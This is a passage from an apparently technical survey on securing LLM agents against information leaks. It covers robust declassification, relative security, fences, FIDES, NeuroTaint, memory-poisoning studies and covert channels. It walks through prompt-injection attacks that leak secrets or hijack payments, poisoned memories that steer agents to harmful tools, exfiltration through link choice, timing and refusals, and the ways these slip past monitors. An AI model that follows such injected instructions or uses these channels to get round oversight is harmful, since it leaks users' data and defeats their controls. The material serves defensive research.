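In *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic consider complete release policies hard to write and even harder to verify. They propose enforcing one important part of such a policy, robust declassification, which Zdancewic and Myers introduced in 2001. It requires that an attacker cannot influence what a program releases or whether it releases anything.

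Write P[a] for the program under attack a. Leaving aside programs that never finish, the requirement for all attacks a and a′ and all starting states M₁ and M₂ is

P[a] looks the same from M₁ and M₂ ⇒ P[a′] looks the same from M₁ and M₂

If an attacker cannot distinguish two secrets with one attack, they cannot distinguish them with any other. So an attacker who interferes with the program learns no more than one who only watches.

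This definition compares four runs, one for each combination of two secrets and two attacks, so *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) expresses it as a 4-safety hyperproperty. Weakening noninterference in this way increases the number of runs needed to show a violation.

Myers and colleagues also give a payment example in which the requirement is too strict. A seller has two confidential pieces of information and releases whichever one a customer buys. The customer's choice is untrusted and determines which piece the program releases, so the program is not robust, even though the seller doesn't mind which one the customer picks. Endorsing the choice solves this by telling the checker to ignore its effect on what the program releases. The calendar assistant needs an endorsement too, because outsiders decide whether to send a meeting request.

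Endorsement can itself create a leak. Cecchetti and colleagues describe a sealed-bid auction in which Bob cannot read Alice's bid but can submit a bid computed as "Alice's bid plus one". If the auctioneer endorses Bob's bid and then opens both, Bob always wins at the lowest possible price. Cecchetti and colleagues therefore forbid programs from endorsing information that its supplier could not have read. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) notes that enforcing their original definition means prohibiting endorsement altogether.

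### Relative security

Dongol's proposal, relative security, uses the agent's own plan as the release policy. It applies to agents that fix a plan before reading anything untrusted. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

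The idea comes from research on processors that save time by guessing which instructions come next, a shortcut that the Spectre and Meltdown attacks exploited. In that research, a program is secure if guessing leaks nothing beyond what the program already leaks when the processor executes instructions in order.

A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker supplies the same content but observes something different because the secrets differ. Let O be the runs of the real agent and V the runs of the reference agent. The definition is

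∀ r₁, r₂ ∈ O: leak(r₁, r₂) ⇒ ∃ v₁, v₂ ∈ V: leak(v₁, v₂), secrets(v₁) = secrets(r₁), secrets(v₂) = secrets(r₂)

The secrets include everything the agent reads from trusted sources and everything already in its memory. The attacker's content must be the same in v₁ and v₂, but it may differ from the content in r₁ and r₂. Two of Dongol's examples show why this matters:

| | Meeting Reply | Reset Code |
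|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | "Send your calendar" | "Also include the reset code" |
| What the real agent reveals | The calendar | The reset code |
| Email that makes the reference agent reveal it | A genuine meeting request | None |
| Verdict | Secure | Insecure |

In Meeting Reply, the user has authorised the agent to send the calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. The attacker's email is not a request, but the agent obeys it and sends the calendar. Two runs with different calendars then produce different replies, which is a leak. The reference agent ignores this email, but it would reveal the same difference in response to a genuine request, so the attacker has learned only what they could have learned by requesting a meeting.

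In Reset Code, the agent's data also includes a private code from another task. Two runs with the same calendar but different codes produce different messages. The plan never sends the code, so no email can make the reference agent send different messages in the two runs. The agent obeys an injection in both examples, but the attacker gains something only in Reset Code.

Relative security can be too permissive because it allows a different email to be chosen for the reference agent. Suppose the plan lets an outsider guess a secret and replies only "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes the agent send the whole secret. For any two secrets, the reference agent's replies differ if the outsider guesses one of them. Relative security therefore accepts the injection, although a single guess normally reveals far less than the whole secret. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative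 security, in which the reference agent's input must be chosen without knowing the secrets. It rejects this injection because, for most pairs of secrets, any fixed guess gets the reply "wrong" for both.

### Revoking tools before the first untrusted read

Dongol also proves that a simple monitor, called a fence, guarantees relative security for every plan. When the agent first reads untrusted content, the fence permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call.

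For example, an agent looks up the user's account number and then summarises an email. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's website with the account number in the address. A fence takes away the agent's fetch tool when it reads the email, so the monitor denies the call, which would otherwise succeed.

The proof matches each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent. Before the first untrusted read, the model has no injected instructions to follow. After that read, the monitor denies every injected call without the attacker noticing, and the reference agent waits during those steps. The attacker sees the same messages from both agents.

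The theorem has several conditions:

- Each injection causes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. It may put secrets in a call's arguments, but neither secrets nor the monitor's responses may determine when it obeys.
- Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor, and the attacker cannot see refusals.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the messages, but not their timing.

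The first condition excludes injected programs that change the plan's data. In one of Dongol's examples, the plan sends the attacker's email back to the attacker, and an injected program first replaces the stored email with a secret. The fence doesn't help, because the plan itself makes the call that leaks the secret. A sandbox that discards the changes injected programs make prevents this, provided the fence also blocks any further reads those programs attempt.

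Revoking the tools later leaves time for an attack:

| When the agent loses the send tool | What an injection can leak |
|---|---|
| Before it reads the email | Nothing |
| After the email but before it reads a new secret | Secrets already in memory |
| After it has read both | The new secret as well |

In a processor, a barrier just before the leaking instruction is enough to stop the leak. In an agent, a prompt injection adds its own leaking call, which the model may make as soon as it has read the email.

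An agent that handles a series of emails needs its send tool back for each one. Restoring the tool in the same conversation is unsafe because the old email is still in the context. Dongol proves that the agent can safely regain the tool in a fresh conversation, as long as the model cannot go on obeying injections forever. But the new conversation must not bring back the old injection. In the attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, the planted instruction returned whenever the app loaded its memory. A fence stops Dongol's model of this attack only if it also treats loading the memory as an untrusted read.

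For the payment agent, a fence has much the same effect as the simple label loop, because the agent loses the pay tool when it opens Larkin's page. Dongol finds a similar drawback when modeling an attack on agents that use GitHub. In the attack, an issue in a public repository makes the agent publish private data in a pull request (a proposed code change). Barring the agent from opening pull requests stops the attack but also keeps the agent from using one to fix the issue.

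### Approving a tool or an exact call

Human approval can let an agent use a tool after reading untrusted content, but the protection depends on what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, and the monitor then allows the next call to the send tool, whatever its arguments. An email has told the model to send private data to an attacker, and the model does so after Alice's approval but before the plan sends her reply. That call uses up the approval, so the attacker receives the data and the monitor blocks Alice's reply.

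If Alice instead approves the exact arguments, the monitor allows an injected call only if it sends the reply she approved. Dongol proves that this is secure against every injection that uses the send tool. The proof again assumes that the model cannot obey injections forever, and also that the attacker cannot observe timing. All of Alice's replies go out, which a fence would have prevented.

Similarly, if the firm's owner approved "the next payment" instead of an exact amount and account, an injection could cause the agent to pay account 0098 under that approval.

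### The 25 example agents

Dongol analysed 25 small agents, each designed to isolate one security question. Ten are secure, nine leak, and the verdicts for the other six depend on further assumptions, such as whether the attacker can see refused requests. Most of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attacks in each example. One agent is allowed to fetch only a newsletter from an approved address. It is secure against two particular injections, but a third could make it fetch the newsletter if a secret is 0 and try a forbidden address otherwise. An attacker who sees whether the fetch happened learns whether the secret is 0.

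The examples also include spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text and adds an instruction not to obey it. Dongol lets the attacker choose how the model behaves, so the model can ignore any marking, and the agent leaks. The same agent is secure if the model always respects the marking. The proof therefore identifies the assumption that spotlighting relies on, but it cannot show how often a real model meets it.

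The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL has checked the theory and all the examples, in about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs. This is strong evidence that the theorems follow from the definitions, but it doesn't show whether a deployed agent satisfies those definitions.

### What relative security accepts

An agent whose monitor denies every call is relatively secure, because it reveals nothing. An overly strict monitor can also ruin a task without affecting the verdict, since the reference agent has the same monitor and fails in the same way. The objection is manageable because developers can test task completion separately, and it also applies to noninterference, which accepts an agent that does nothing.

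Flaws in the plan are harder to handle. If the plan sends the firm's balance to anyone who asks, relative security also accepts an injection that obtains the balance. Dongol leaves the planner's correctness out of scope, so someone has to check separately that the plan reveals only what it should.

Changing the agent's tools can also change the verdict unexpectedly. Suppose the plan emails a secret to an outsider by design, and an injection reveals the same secret by fetching a web page. The agent satisfies relative security because the reference agent also reveals the secret. If the developer then revokes the email tool, the reference agent no longer reveals it, and the same web leak becomes a violation. A firm would have to repeat the analysis whenever it added or removed a tool.

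The most serious gap for the firm is hijacking. If a forged page makes the agent pay 420 dollars to account 0098, the firm loses the money but the payment reveals no secret, so relative security allows it. Run A passes for the same reason. Relative security addresses the rule about the balance, but the firm needs another defence for the rule about web influence on payments.

The definition also does not apply to the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after reading the previous result, because such an agent has no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. Dongol excludes tools whose replies depend on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker. AttriGuard reruns an ordinary agent on text with the injections weakened, but this tests individual calls and does not limit what an attacker can learn overall.

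### A release policy or a reference agent

The definitions require different work from the developer:

| Requirement | What the developer supplies | Meeting Reply | Reset Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noninterference | Labels for secret and public data | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delimited release | A list of permitted releases for the task | Accepted if the list includes the calendar | Rejected unless the list includes the code |
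| Robust declassification | Endorsements for untrusted input that may affect a release | Accepted if the developer endorses the test for a meeting request | Rejected |
| Relative security | A fixed plan and a monitor | Accepted | Rejected |

With a reference agent, the developer doesn't have to write a release policy for every task. But the plan then becomes the policy, and in many agents a language model writes a new plan for each request. Unless somebody reviews these plans, the model's output determines what outsiders may learn. A short list of permitted releases may be easier to review than a plan with dozens of branches.

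Dongol offers a way to combine the two. Let δ be a function that extracts the information an outsider may learn, such as the calendar without the reset code. If the reference agent reveals no more than δ extracts, and the real agent is relatively secure, then the real agent also reveals no more than that. A reviewer can therefore check the plan against a release policy without considering injections, and the result also holds for the agent under attack. This is probably the best use of relative security where a fixed plan is practical.

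Relative security is still defined by comparing runs, so a monitor that checks only one run cannot detect violations without false alarms. Dongol's disproofs provide concrete tests, each with two secrets, one malicious input and the difference the attacker would see. A monitor can enforce a fence on a single run, but the fence also blocks calls that would have revealed nothing.

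## How much passes through the choice of tool

In run A, Larkin's page supplied none of the payment's arguments, only a reason to pay today. Several of the systems described so far would accept that payment because they check what a call contains, not why the agent made it. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Costa and colleagues leave one kind of implicit flow open in FIDES because, they argue, someone watching the agent's tool calls can infer only "limited information" from its decisions. Cai and colleagues treat implicit flow as a route for attacks that can't be found by inspecting arguments. *From Agent Traces to Trust* similarly concludes that "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone".

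The two sides are partly discussing different rules. Costa and colleagues estimate how much of a secret the agent's choices reveal, whereas Cai and colleagues mostly address untrusted text that changes those choices. Counting bits is a reasonable way to measure how much of a secret leaks, but a poor way to measure the effect of untrusted text.

### A decision with no visible branch

In an ordinary program, a system can label a branch such as "if late_fee". An agent built on the usual loop has no such line in its code, because the choice to pay, ask the user or do neither happens inside the model's network. The trace shows which option the model chose, but not which words in the conversation led to that choice.

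FIDES and LLMbda cautiously treat every decision as a branch on everything the model has read. Garby and colleagues point out that their theorem holds however the system turns a response into code, so the conversation's label still applies if a malicious response produces unexpected code.

### What the two FIDES policies check

FIDES computes a label for the decision to make a tool call, but only its integrity policy uses that label. Its confidentiality policy checks only the call's arguments.

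Suppose Larkin offers its customers' agents two tools that take no arguments, confirm_payment() and request_extension(). The firm's agent reads the balance and calls one of them. The call has the label {S} because the balance was in the context. The integrity policy accepts the call because the label does not contain U. The confidentiality policy has no arguments to check, so it accepts the call too, and Larkin learns whether the firm can afford the invoice.

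FIDES therefore lets secrets influence the choice of tool but largely prevents untrusted text from doing so, except through any short answers that a policy permits.

### Counting the bits

The limit for fixed-format answers also applies to actions: an outsider who sees m choices among n actions learns at most m × log₂ n bits. One choice among eight visible actions carries at most 3 bits. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits. Four choices can distinguish only 8⁴ = 4,096 values, but five can distinguish 8⁵ = 32,768. An agent could therefore reveal the whole code in five tool calls without putting a digit in any argument.

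This is an upper limit. To reach it, the agent would have to use its choices as a cipher, and the outsider would have to see all of them. An agent that is doing its job usually reveals much less. If it asks Larkin for an extension, Larkin may infer that the balance is below 420 dollars, but not the exact amount. An injection could make the agent use a cipher, but once the agent had read the injection, the integrity policy would block the calls, as long as the developer had classed those tools as consequential.

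In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured a similar leak through an agent's choice of web pages. Their attacker places a link on a page that the agent reads. The link leads to a site with references on different topics, and the agent opens the one that suits its task. The attacker never tells the agent to reveal anything and sees only which reference the agent requested.

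When the agent had four references to choose from, the attacker correctly inferred what it was looking for 93.8% of the time. With sixteen, accuracy fell to 50%. If the errors were spread evenly over the other options, the attacker gained about 1.6 bits per choice from the short list, out of a possible 2, and about 1.0 from the long one, out of a possible 4. Longer lists can therefore carry less information in practice, because the agent's choice becomes less predictable.

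The attacker did better by starting with broad topics and narrowing them down. The full attack, tested on 500 questions from the website StackExchange, used about 6.5 rounds per question. It recovered the main concepts in the questions with an F1 score of 0.89. This score combines precision, the share of reported items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the method reports:

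F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In one configuration, Liang and colleagues replaced the agent's real choices with random ones, and the score fell from 0.81 to 0.10. The information therefore came from the choices rather than from good guesses about what people ask.

Adding FIDES lowered the score on the StackExchange questions only from 0.89 to 0.87. FIDES normally labels the user's request as public and so does not hide it. If the request were labeled secret, the simple label loop would block every visit to the attacker's site, because the address inherits the label of the context. The small drop is therefore probably due more to the usual labels than to a limit on what stricter labels could achieve.

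Liang and colleagues reduced the leak by having the agent fetch every page linked from a site and then choose among local copies. This lowered the F1 score to 0.39 but took 4.3 times as many page fetches. The method works for reading, where the extra requests do little harm, but not for payments, because a firm cannot make every possible payment to hide which one it chose.

Some secrets are so small that even a low limit does not protect them. Whether a patient has tested positive for a disease is one bit, so a single choice of tool can reveal it completely.

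### One bit can be enough to cause harm

For integrity, the number of bits an attacker controls is a poor measure of the damage they can do. *MemMorph* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can respond to a server problem with diagnose_process(), which inspects the logs, or terminate_instance(), which shuts the server down. An attacker who controls this one-bit choice can take a service offline, while one who controls which of eight newsletters an agent summarises first has three bits but can do little harm.

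A designer therefore cannot make this channel safe by narrowing it, because even a choice between two options can include a harmful one. It is more useful to ask how much harm the worst available option could do and how easily outside text can make the agent choose it. The designer can then remove that option or require approval for it.

### NeuroTaint: would the call have happened anyway?

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint, an auditing tool that looks for such influence after a run has finished. It reads the agent's log and tries to connect each sensitive call to the sources that affected it. It covers explicit flows, implicit flows and what Cai and colleagues call asynchronous provenance reuse, in which content passes through memory or another agent before it affects the call, explicitly or implicitly.

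NeuroTaint works in three steps:

1. It builds a graph of how data from each source moves through tools and memory, and it saves the labels so that they survive the end of a session.
2. At each sensitive call, it compares the arguments with the sources that could have reached them. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, and then for similar meaning.
3. If it finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a language model whether the agent would still make the same call with the same arguments. The answer "no" counts as evidence of an implicit flow.

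The third step applies the idea behind noninterference, but a judge model predicts the second run instead of the agent performing it. In *The Oversight Gap*, models that had to predict a second run did no better than models that saw only the first. The judge in NeuroTaint has an easier task because it only has to predict whether a call would happen, not what value it would contain. Its prediction is still not checked against a real second run.

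### Results on TaintBench

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own benchmark of 400 scenarios. It covers 20 agent frameworks, and half of the scenarios contain a flow from a source to a sink. The agents ran on GPT-4.1-mini, a small older model. The comparison system is a baseline that they call FIDES:

| Type of scenario | Number | NeuroTaint raised an alarm | Baseline raised an alarm |
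|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit flow | 130 | 122 | 86 |
| Flow through memory or another agent | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Implicit flow | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| No flow | 200 | 16 | 106 |

Overall, NeuroTaint's F1 score was 0.928 and the baseline's was 0.522. However, the baseline is a rule about paths, not the full FIDES planner. It treats a path from a source tool to a sink tool as strong evidence of a flow. It never raised an alarm in four of the 20 frameworks, and those four account for 40 of its 92 misses.

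The real planner would behave differently. In the scenario where a poisoned search result redirects the agent's findings to an outside address, FIDES would refuse the call under its integrity policy if the planner had read the result and the developer had classed the tool as consequential. It would not need to show that the result caused the call. The experiment shows that NeuroTaint finds flows much better than a crude path rule does, but it provides little evidence of how well FIDES prevents them.

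The result for implicit flows is promising but incomplete. All 40 scenarios in that class contain a flow, so they can't be used to measure a false-alarm rate. In the nearest available test, 140 scenarios where the agent uses a source and a sink but nothing flows between them, NeuroTaint raised only one false alarm. That result is more impressive if the sources gave the agent a plausible reason to act, as Larkin's late-fee notice does. However, NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in all 14 cases where an output merely shared a topic with a source.

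The benchmark also becomes harder to interpret with better models. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell from 0.935 to 0.547, probably in part because the model refused some attacks before they reached a sink. TaintBench labels each scenario by what is supposed to happen, so an attack that fails counts as a flow that NeuroTaint missed.

An audit after the run cannot stop a payment. *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test before privileged actions. It removes one part of the context at a time, estimates how much each part contributed to the proposed action, and intervenes only if an untrusted part contributed more than the user's request. This requirement is weaker than forbidding any untrusted influence. It would probably allow run A, because the owner did ask the agent to pay Larkin.

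### Stored memories that choose the tool

Attacks on long-term memory are more direct evidence of how easily text can change an agent's choice of tool. In *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) took 36 real tools from each of two agent frameworks and gave every tool a safe and a risky variant. An attacker used ordinary conversation to make the agent store a preference for the risky variant. The researchers then cleared the conversation and gave the agent a harmless task, so only the stored memory could carry the attacker's influence.

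| Memory | Agent chose the risky tool | Agent took steps in an unsafe order |
|---|---|---|
| Empty, or containing only harmless entries | 0% | 0% |
| Containing the attacker's entry | 97.2–100% | 52.8–69.4% |

The ranges cover GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in both frameworks. The agents chose the risky tools even though the tools' descriptions marked them as harmful. Adding 100 harmless memories lowered the success rate only slightly, to between 91.7% and 100%.

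The system prompt made the attack easier by telling the agent to give stored preferences priority over its default guidelines, but the attack still succeeded in at least 94.4% of trials without that instruction. An agent usually should follow its user's stored preferences, so the same choice would have been correct if the user had asked for that tool. The agent mistook an attacker's preference for the user's, and it could have avoided this only with a reliable record of where the memory came from.

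Xu and colleagues also tried storing system rules separately from user preferences and telling the model that the rules take precedence. In the LangChain framework, this reduced the success rate for Claude from 97.2% to 2.8%. In the LlamaIndex framework, the rate was still 58.3% for Claude and 100% for Gemini. Separate storage helps the system distinguish rules from preferences, but here compliance with the rules still depended on the model.

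Summarising conversations before storing them was a partial defence. The attacker's preference survived in only 61–64% of trials, but the attack worked in every trial where the preference survived.

The *MemMorph* attack stores records that look like technical facts, incident reports and company policies but favour the risky tool. Three such records in a memory with 300 harmless ones led agents to choose that tool in up to 85.9% of cases. The ten models tested included GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which are no longer current. This attack is more like the forged late-fee notice because it gives the agent a reason to act instead of a command, so a filter that searches for commands would not detect it.

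An attacker may not need to talk to the agent either. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) shows that outside content can make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented memories about the user, which can later affect their use of tools. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed one poisoned tool result in each of 155 long sequences of tasks and followed what happened in later sessions. All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. The study measured separately whether the system stored the text, whether it later retrieved the text, and whether the agent then did what the attacker wanted. An agent can retrieve a planted instruction and ignore it, so the rates near 100% in the other study may not carry over to every agent.

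### What the six views do with the choice

The six views treat this flow very differently, and some are stricter about untrusted text than about secrets:

| View | Untrusted text that changes the choice | Secrets that show in the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Label the data | FIDES blocks consequential calls, apart from permitted short answers | FIDES leaves this open |
| Separate the planner | The planner never reads the text, but fixed-format answers can still select a branch | A plan that branches on a secret can reveal it |
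| Tag each value | PACT and PACE leave this open; Conflux covers it if its record is complete | CaMeL covers this where it labels branches correctly |
| Prove the whole program secure | LLMbda labels the decision, so a check can stop the call | LLMbda does the same, though a halt can still leak |
| Compare runs | Reruns can reveal it; separate copies prevent it | Same |
| Require something weaker | Relative security allows it | Relative security allows whatever the plan could already reveal |

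*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes another weaker requirement. An agent's decision may depend on the task-relevant parts of untrusted data, but changing the rest of that data must not affect the decision. For example, an agent paying an invoice may pay early to avoid a late fee, but a hidden instruction to buy a software license must have no effect. AttriGuard (He et al.) makes a similar distinction.

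This requirement matches what the firm's owner probably wants better than noninterference does. It excludes commands unrelated to the task, but a forged late-fee notice is just as relevant as a genuine one, so the firm still needs another way to check whether the page is accurate.

### What would settle the question

There is no figure yet for how much an agent's choices reveal about secrets to a realistic observer during ordinary work. To measure this, researchers could keep the public inputs fixed, vary the secret, run the agent many times and record only the calls that the observer can see. They should then repeat the test with an attacker who supplies the options, as Liang and colleagues did. If the choices reveal a small fraction of a bit about a bank balance, leaving the flow open is reasonable. If they reveal 1.6 bits each, nine choices could be enough to expose a four-digit code.

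For integrity, a useful test would contain attacks that change only the decision, such as a false deadline or a misleading reason to prefer one approved supplier over another. It should run these attacks against PACT, PACE and the full FIDES planner with their policies switched on. It should determine what caused a call by rerunning the agent without the source instead of asking a judge. It also needs many cases in which the agent reads the source but would have acted the same way without it, to measure how much legitimate work a defence blocks. The results should include what the attacker gained, because a count of bits would rank shutting down a server below reordering newsletters.

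The memory experiments give a good reason not to let untrusted text influence the choice of tool when a tool can do serious damage. The experiments with the highest attack success rates used models that are no longer the newest, and current models may be better at ignoring planted commands. A plausible but false reason is harder to resist than a planted command, because users often want the agent to act on reasons it finds in its sources.

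## How much leaves through channels without labels

A label check protects only the data that passes through it. An outsider may notice how long an agent takes to reply, how long its messages are, or that an expected message never arrived, and these signals usually carry no label. Such a signal is a covert channel if someone deliberately uses it to send information, and a side channel if it leaks information as a by-product of ordinary work.

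Researchers disagree about how much these channels matter. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents. They accept that it cannot remove every covert channel and aim to leave only "low-bandwidth, modelable, and monitorable residual risks". Liang and colleagues reconstructed users' questions from the pages that agents visited, and concluded that existing defences are "largely ineffective" against such leaks.

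### What a proof assumes about the observer

Every proof of noninterference defines what the observer can see. It doesn't rule out leaks through anything outside that definition, such as how long the run takes.

Suppose Larkin Paper asks whether its invoice has arrived. The agent always answers "Received", but when the balance is low it first asks the owner what to do, so the answer takes three hours instead of three seconds. The agent satisfies noninterference for the content of its messages, but Larkin can still guess from the delay that money is tight.

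The LLMbda theorem leaves out how long a run takes, and Dongol's fence assumes that the attacker cannot observe timing. *PerMIT* (2026), which gives a machine-checked proof for a system that protects agents' long-term memory, also excludes timing and termination. The exclusion is fairly narrow, because if the agent reads a clock through a tool, the system stores the reading as untrusted data, which the proof covers. The proof does not cover delays that an outside party measures.

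The same proof treats the memory store as unlimited. A real store fills up, and an error message would let an attacker influence the protected part of the agent by storing enough text to trigger it. *PerMIT* therefore requires the system to delete untrusted entries silently. That closes the channel, but the agent may lose a document without warning.

### Channels by what an outsider observes

| What the outsider observes | What it could reveal in the payment example |
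|---|---|
| Which web pages the agent visits, and what it opens there | The firm is looking for a short-term loan |
| Whether and when a call happens | The owner had to approve the payment first |
| The length of a message | The agent attached a long explanation |
| An error or a refusal | The balance is too low for the payment |
| A request that fetching a link sets off | Whatever the address of the request contains |

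Some of these signals could carry labels. For example, a web address is an argument of the fetch tool, so a system can check it. Delays are harder to label because they are not values in the agent's program.

### What web requests reveal

Liang and colleagues also compared the choice of link with five other signals, in a task where only one of four references matched what the agent needed. They redesigned the page for each signal so that, for example, the number of requests or the delay before a request would depend on which reference the agent wanted.

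| Signal | Attempts that produced a signal | Correct when there was a signal | Estimated bits per attempt | Seconds per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which link the agent opened | 98.7% | 93.8% | 1.5 | 6.4 |
| Whether a request arrived | 95.8% | 89.6% | 1.3 | 12.6 |
| Number of requests | 90.2% | 73.5% | 0.7 | 15.8 |
| Order of requests | 94.1% | 67.9% | 0.6 | 14.2 |
| Delay before a request | 87.3% | 58.6% | 0.3 | 26.5 |
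| Amount of data fetched | 41.5% | 62.4% | 0.2 | 9.3 |

A random guess among the four references would be right 25% of the time, and a perfect signal would carry 2 bits. The estimates in bits follow from the other columns, assuming that errors fall evenly on the three wrong references and that a missing signal reveals nothing. By these estimates, the choice of link revealed about 20 times as much information per second as the delay. However, the page was designed to produce the delays, so the experiment does not show how much an agent's natural delays reveal.

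The full attack, which relied on the agent's choice of link, also worked across conversations. Liang and colleagues used 378 turns from 26 user profiles to reconstruct facts such as where a user lived and what they did for work, with an F1 score of 0.80. The agents ran on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. When the researchers instead planted commands telling the agents to send out private data, only 0.38% of attempts succeeded. Models that resist such commands can still reveal a lot through choices that make sense for the task.

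The setup favoured the attacker. The researchers put their link on 2,600 pages that agents had visited early in trial runs, whereas a real attacker would usually control far fewer. The main scores also leave out the 6% of StackExchange questions and 17% of conversation turns for which the attacker obtained no usable sequence of choices.

FIDES barely reduced the leak, which is puzzling. Labeling requests as public, the usual practice, would not explain this, because Liang and colleagues labeled the user's question and other private data as confidential. With those labels, the simple label loop would have blocked nearly every visit to the attacker's site. Their setup may have treated a link copied from a page as public and ignored the label on the choice between links, but they describe the configuration only briefly.

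### A refusal is an output

When a monitor blocks a call, the block itself conveys information. The agent learns that the call failed and can act on that later, and an outsider may notice that a payment or reply did not arrive. Whether this reveals a secret depends on how the monitor decided to block the call.

Let m(q, h) be the monitor's decision, allow or refuse, on a request q when the protected data is h. The decision reveals nothing about h if

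m(q, h) = m(q, h′) for all h and h′

A limit of 500 dollars per payment meets this condition, because the monitor refuses a payment of 600 dollars whatever the balance is. Suppose instead that the firm forbids payments that would leave less than 1,000 dollars in the account. If the monitor refuses to pay Larkin's 420 dollars, anyone who knows the rule learns that the balance is below 1,420 dollars. Each decision reveals at most one bit, but an agent that can repeat the request with different amounts can narrow down the balance, just as it can with CaMeL's retry loop.

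A check on labels assigned by source usually meets the condition, because the labels do not depend on the data's contents. A check that reads the data may not meet it. For example, FlowSeal uses a language model to check whether a message reveals anything from a protected record, so the result can depend on what the record contains.

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an agent could pass on what it learns from a refusal. In the main example, an injected instruction makes an agent request a protected system file. The monitor refuses, and the agent then emails an outsider that the file exists. The email contains no data from the file, so a system that tracks only the results of successful calls would not flag it.

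Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refusal and blocks the agent's next call if it finds a link between the two. In a test, ARM blocked the email, while a simple check of the call history let it through. But the monitor had refused the file request because the file's path matched a forbidden pattern. It would have given the same refusal if the file had not existed, so the agent learned only about the rule. A refusal would reveal that the file exists if the system answered "permission denied" for files that exist and "not found" for those that don't.

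The evidence for this defence is limited. Chinaei tested three hand-built attacks, only one of which involved a refusal, and did not test frontier models or measure false alarms in ordinary work. The comparison system was not FIDES, whose integrity policy would probably have blocked the email.

The rule could also be disruptive. If an agent misspelled a file name and got a refusal, the rule would block its next call, however harmless. The published algorithm records that second refusal too, so it appears to block every later call in the session. Yet Chinaei warns that the monitor can miss leaks that come several calls later, which suggests that the block is meant to lapse. Either way, a firm would probably do better to make refusals independent of secrets than to block the calls that follow them.

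### Leaks that appear only in network traffic

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that automatically fetch a preview of any link a user mentions. The preview puts the page's title and description in the model's context, even if the user never sees them. The researchers planted instructions in this text and elsewhere on the page, then recorded all requests that reached their server.

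With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the agent sent a request to that server in 88.1% of 480 runs. It sent none in 120 runs with harmless pages. The final answer to the user looked normal in 95% of the successful attacks, so a monitor that read only the answers would have missed those attacks.

Instructing the agent to split the secret across several requests made each request look less suspicious but made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in about 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when it sent the secret at once. The share of runs whose first request contained recognisable private data fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. The paper also reports 15.8% for the first three requests, which cannot be right under its own definition because those three include the first.

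The experiment shows that such leaks are possible but not how common they are. Lan and colleagues put the secret directly in the context, used a minimal system prompt and tested only one model, which was far weaker than current ones.

This leak also does not show that labels fail, because the secret left in the address of a web request, which is an explicit flow into a tool argument. If the secret carried the label S, a check like the confidentiality policy in FIDES would block the request. However, the surrounding program fetches the preview without a tool call, so a monitor on the model's tool calls would still miss it. The network connection needs its own check.

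### Answers, arguments and echoed results

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, compared where private data became visible in different agents. The attacker was an ordinary user who asked the agent to reveal the data it was using. For each of 30 requests, repeated with five random seeds, the researchers recorded whether any of the private items the agent had selected appeared, and whether all of them did:

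| Private data and where it appeared | Any item appeared | All items appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Memory records, in an answer or a proposed action | 100% | 100% |
| Retrieved documents, in an answer | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Private data, in the arguments of a tool call | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Private data, in a tool result repeated to the user | 37–100% | 36–100% |

The ranges cover five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. Most of the leakage through tools came from explicit cues in the requests to reveal data. When Huang and colleagues removed those cues, at most 6.7% of requests exposed anything through the tools. The document store held only five documents, so these percentages are a poor guide to leakage in real systems.

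Labels could cover every output in this table if a developer checked each one, so the comparison is more useful for deciding where to put checks than for estimating how much escapes a complete label system. Searching outputs for exact matches also misses some private information. Human reviewers found private information in 100 of 200 sampled outputs, and the exact-match test had missed 12 of those 100.

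### Fixed time slots, padding and templates

A system can close a timing channel by sending messages on a schedule that does not depend on secrets. Metere (2026) tested this in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, using a program that encoded secret bits in the gaps between messages. Metere measured the mutual information I(X; Y) between each secret bit X and the bit Y that a receiver recovered. I(X; Y) is 1 if the receiver recovers every bit and 0 if the recovered bits are unrelated to the secret.

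Rounding the sending times left about a fifth of the timing channel open. Releasing messages at a fixed pace reduced it to zero, assuming the agent sends messages fast enough that one is always waiting. A slower agent can leave a slot empty, and an outsider can see the gap. Filling empty slots with dummy messages would hide the gap, but this option is off by default in Metere's monitor because it is intrusive.

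Zhao and colleagues propose similar measures for other signals:

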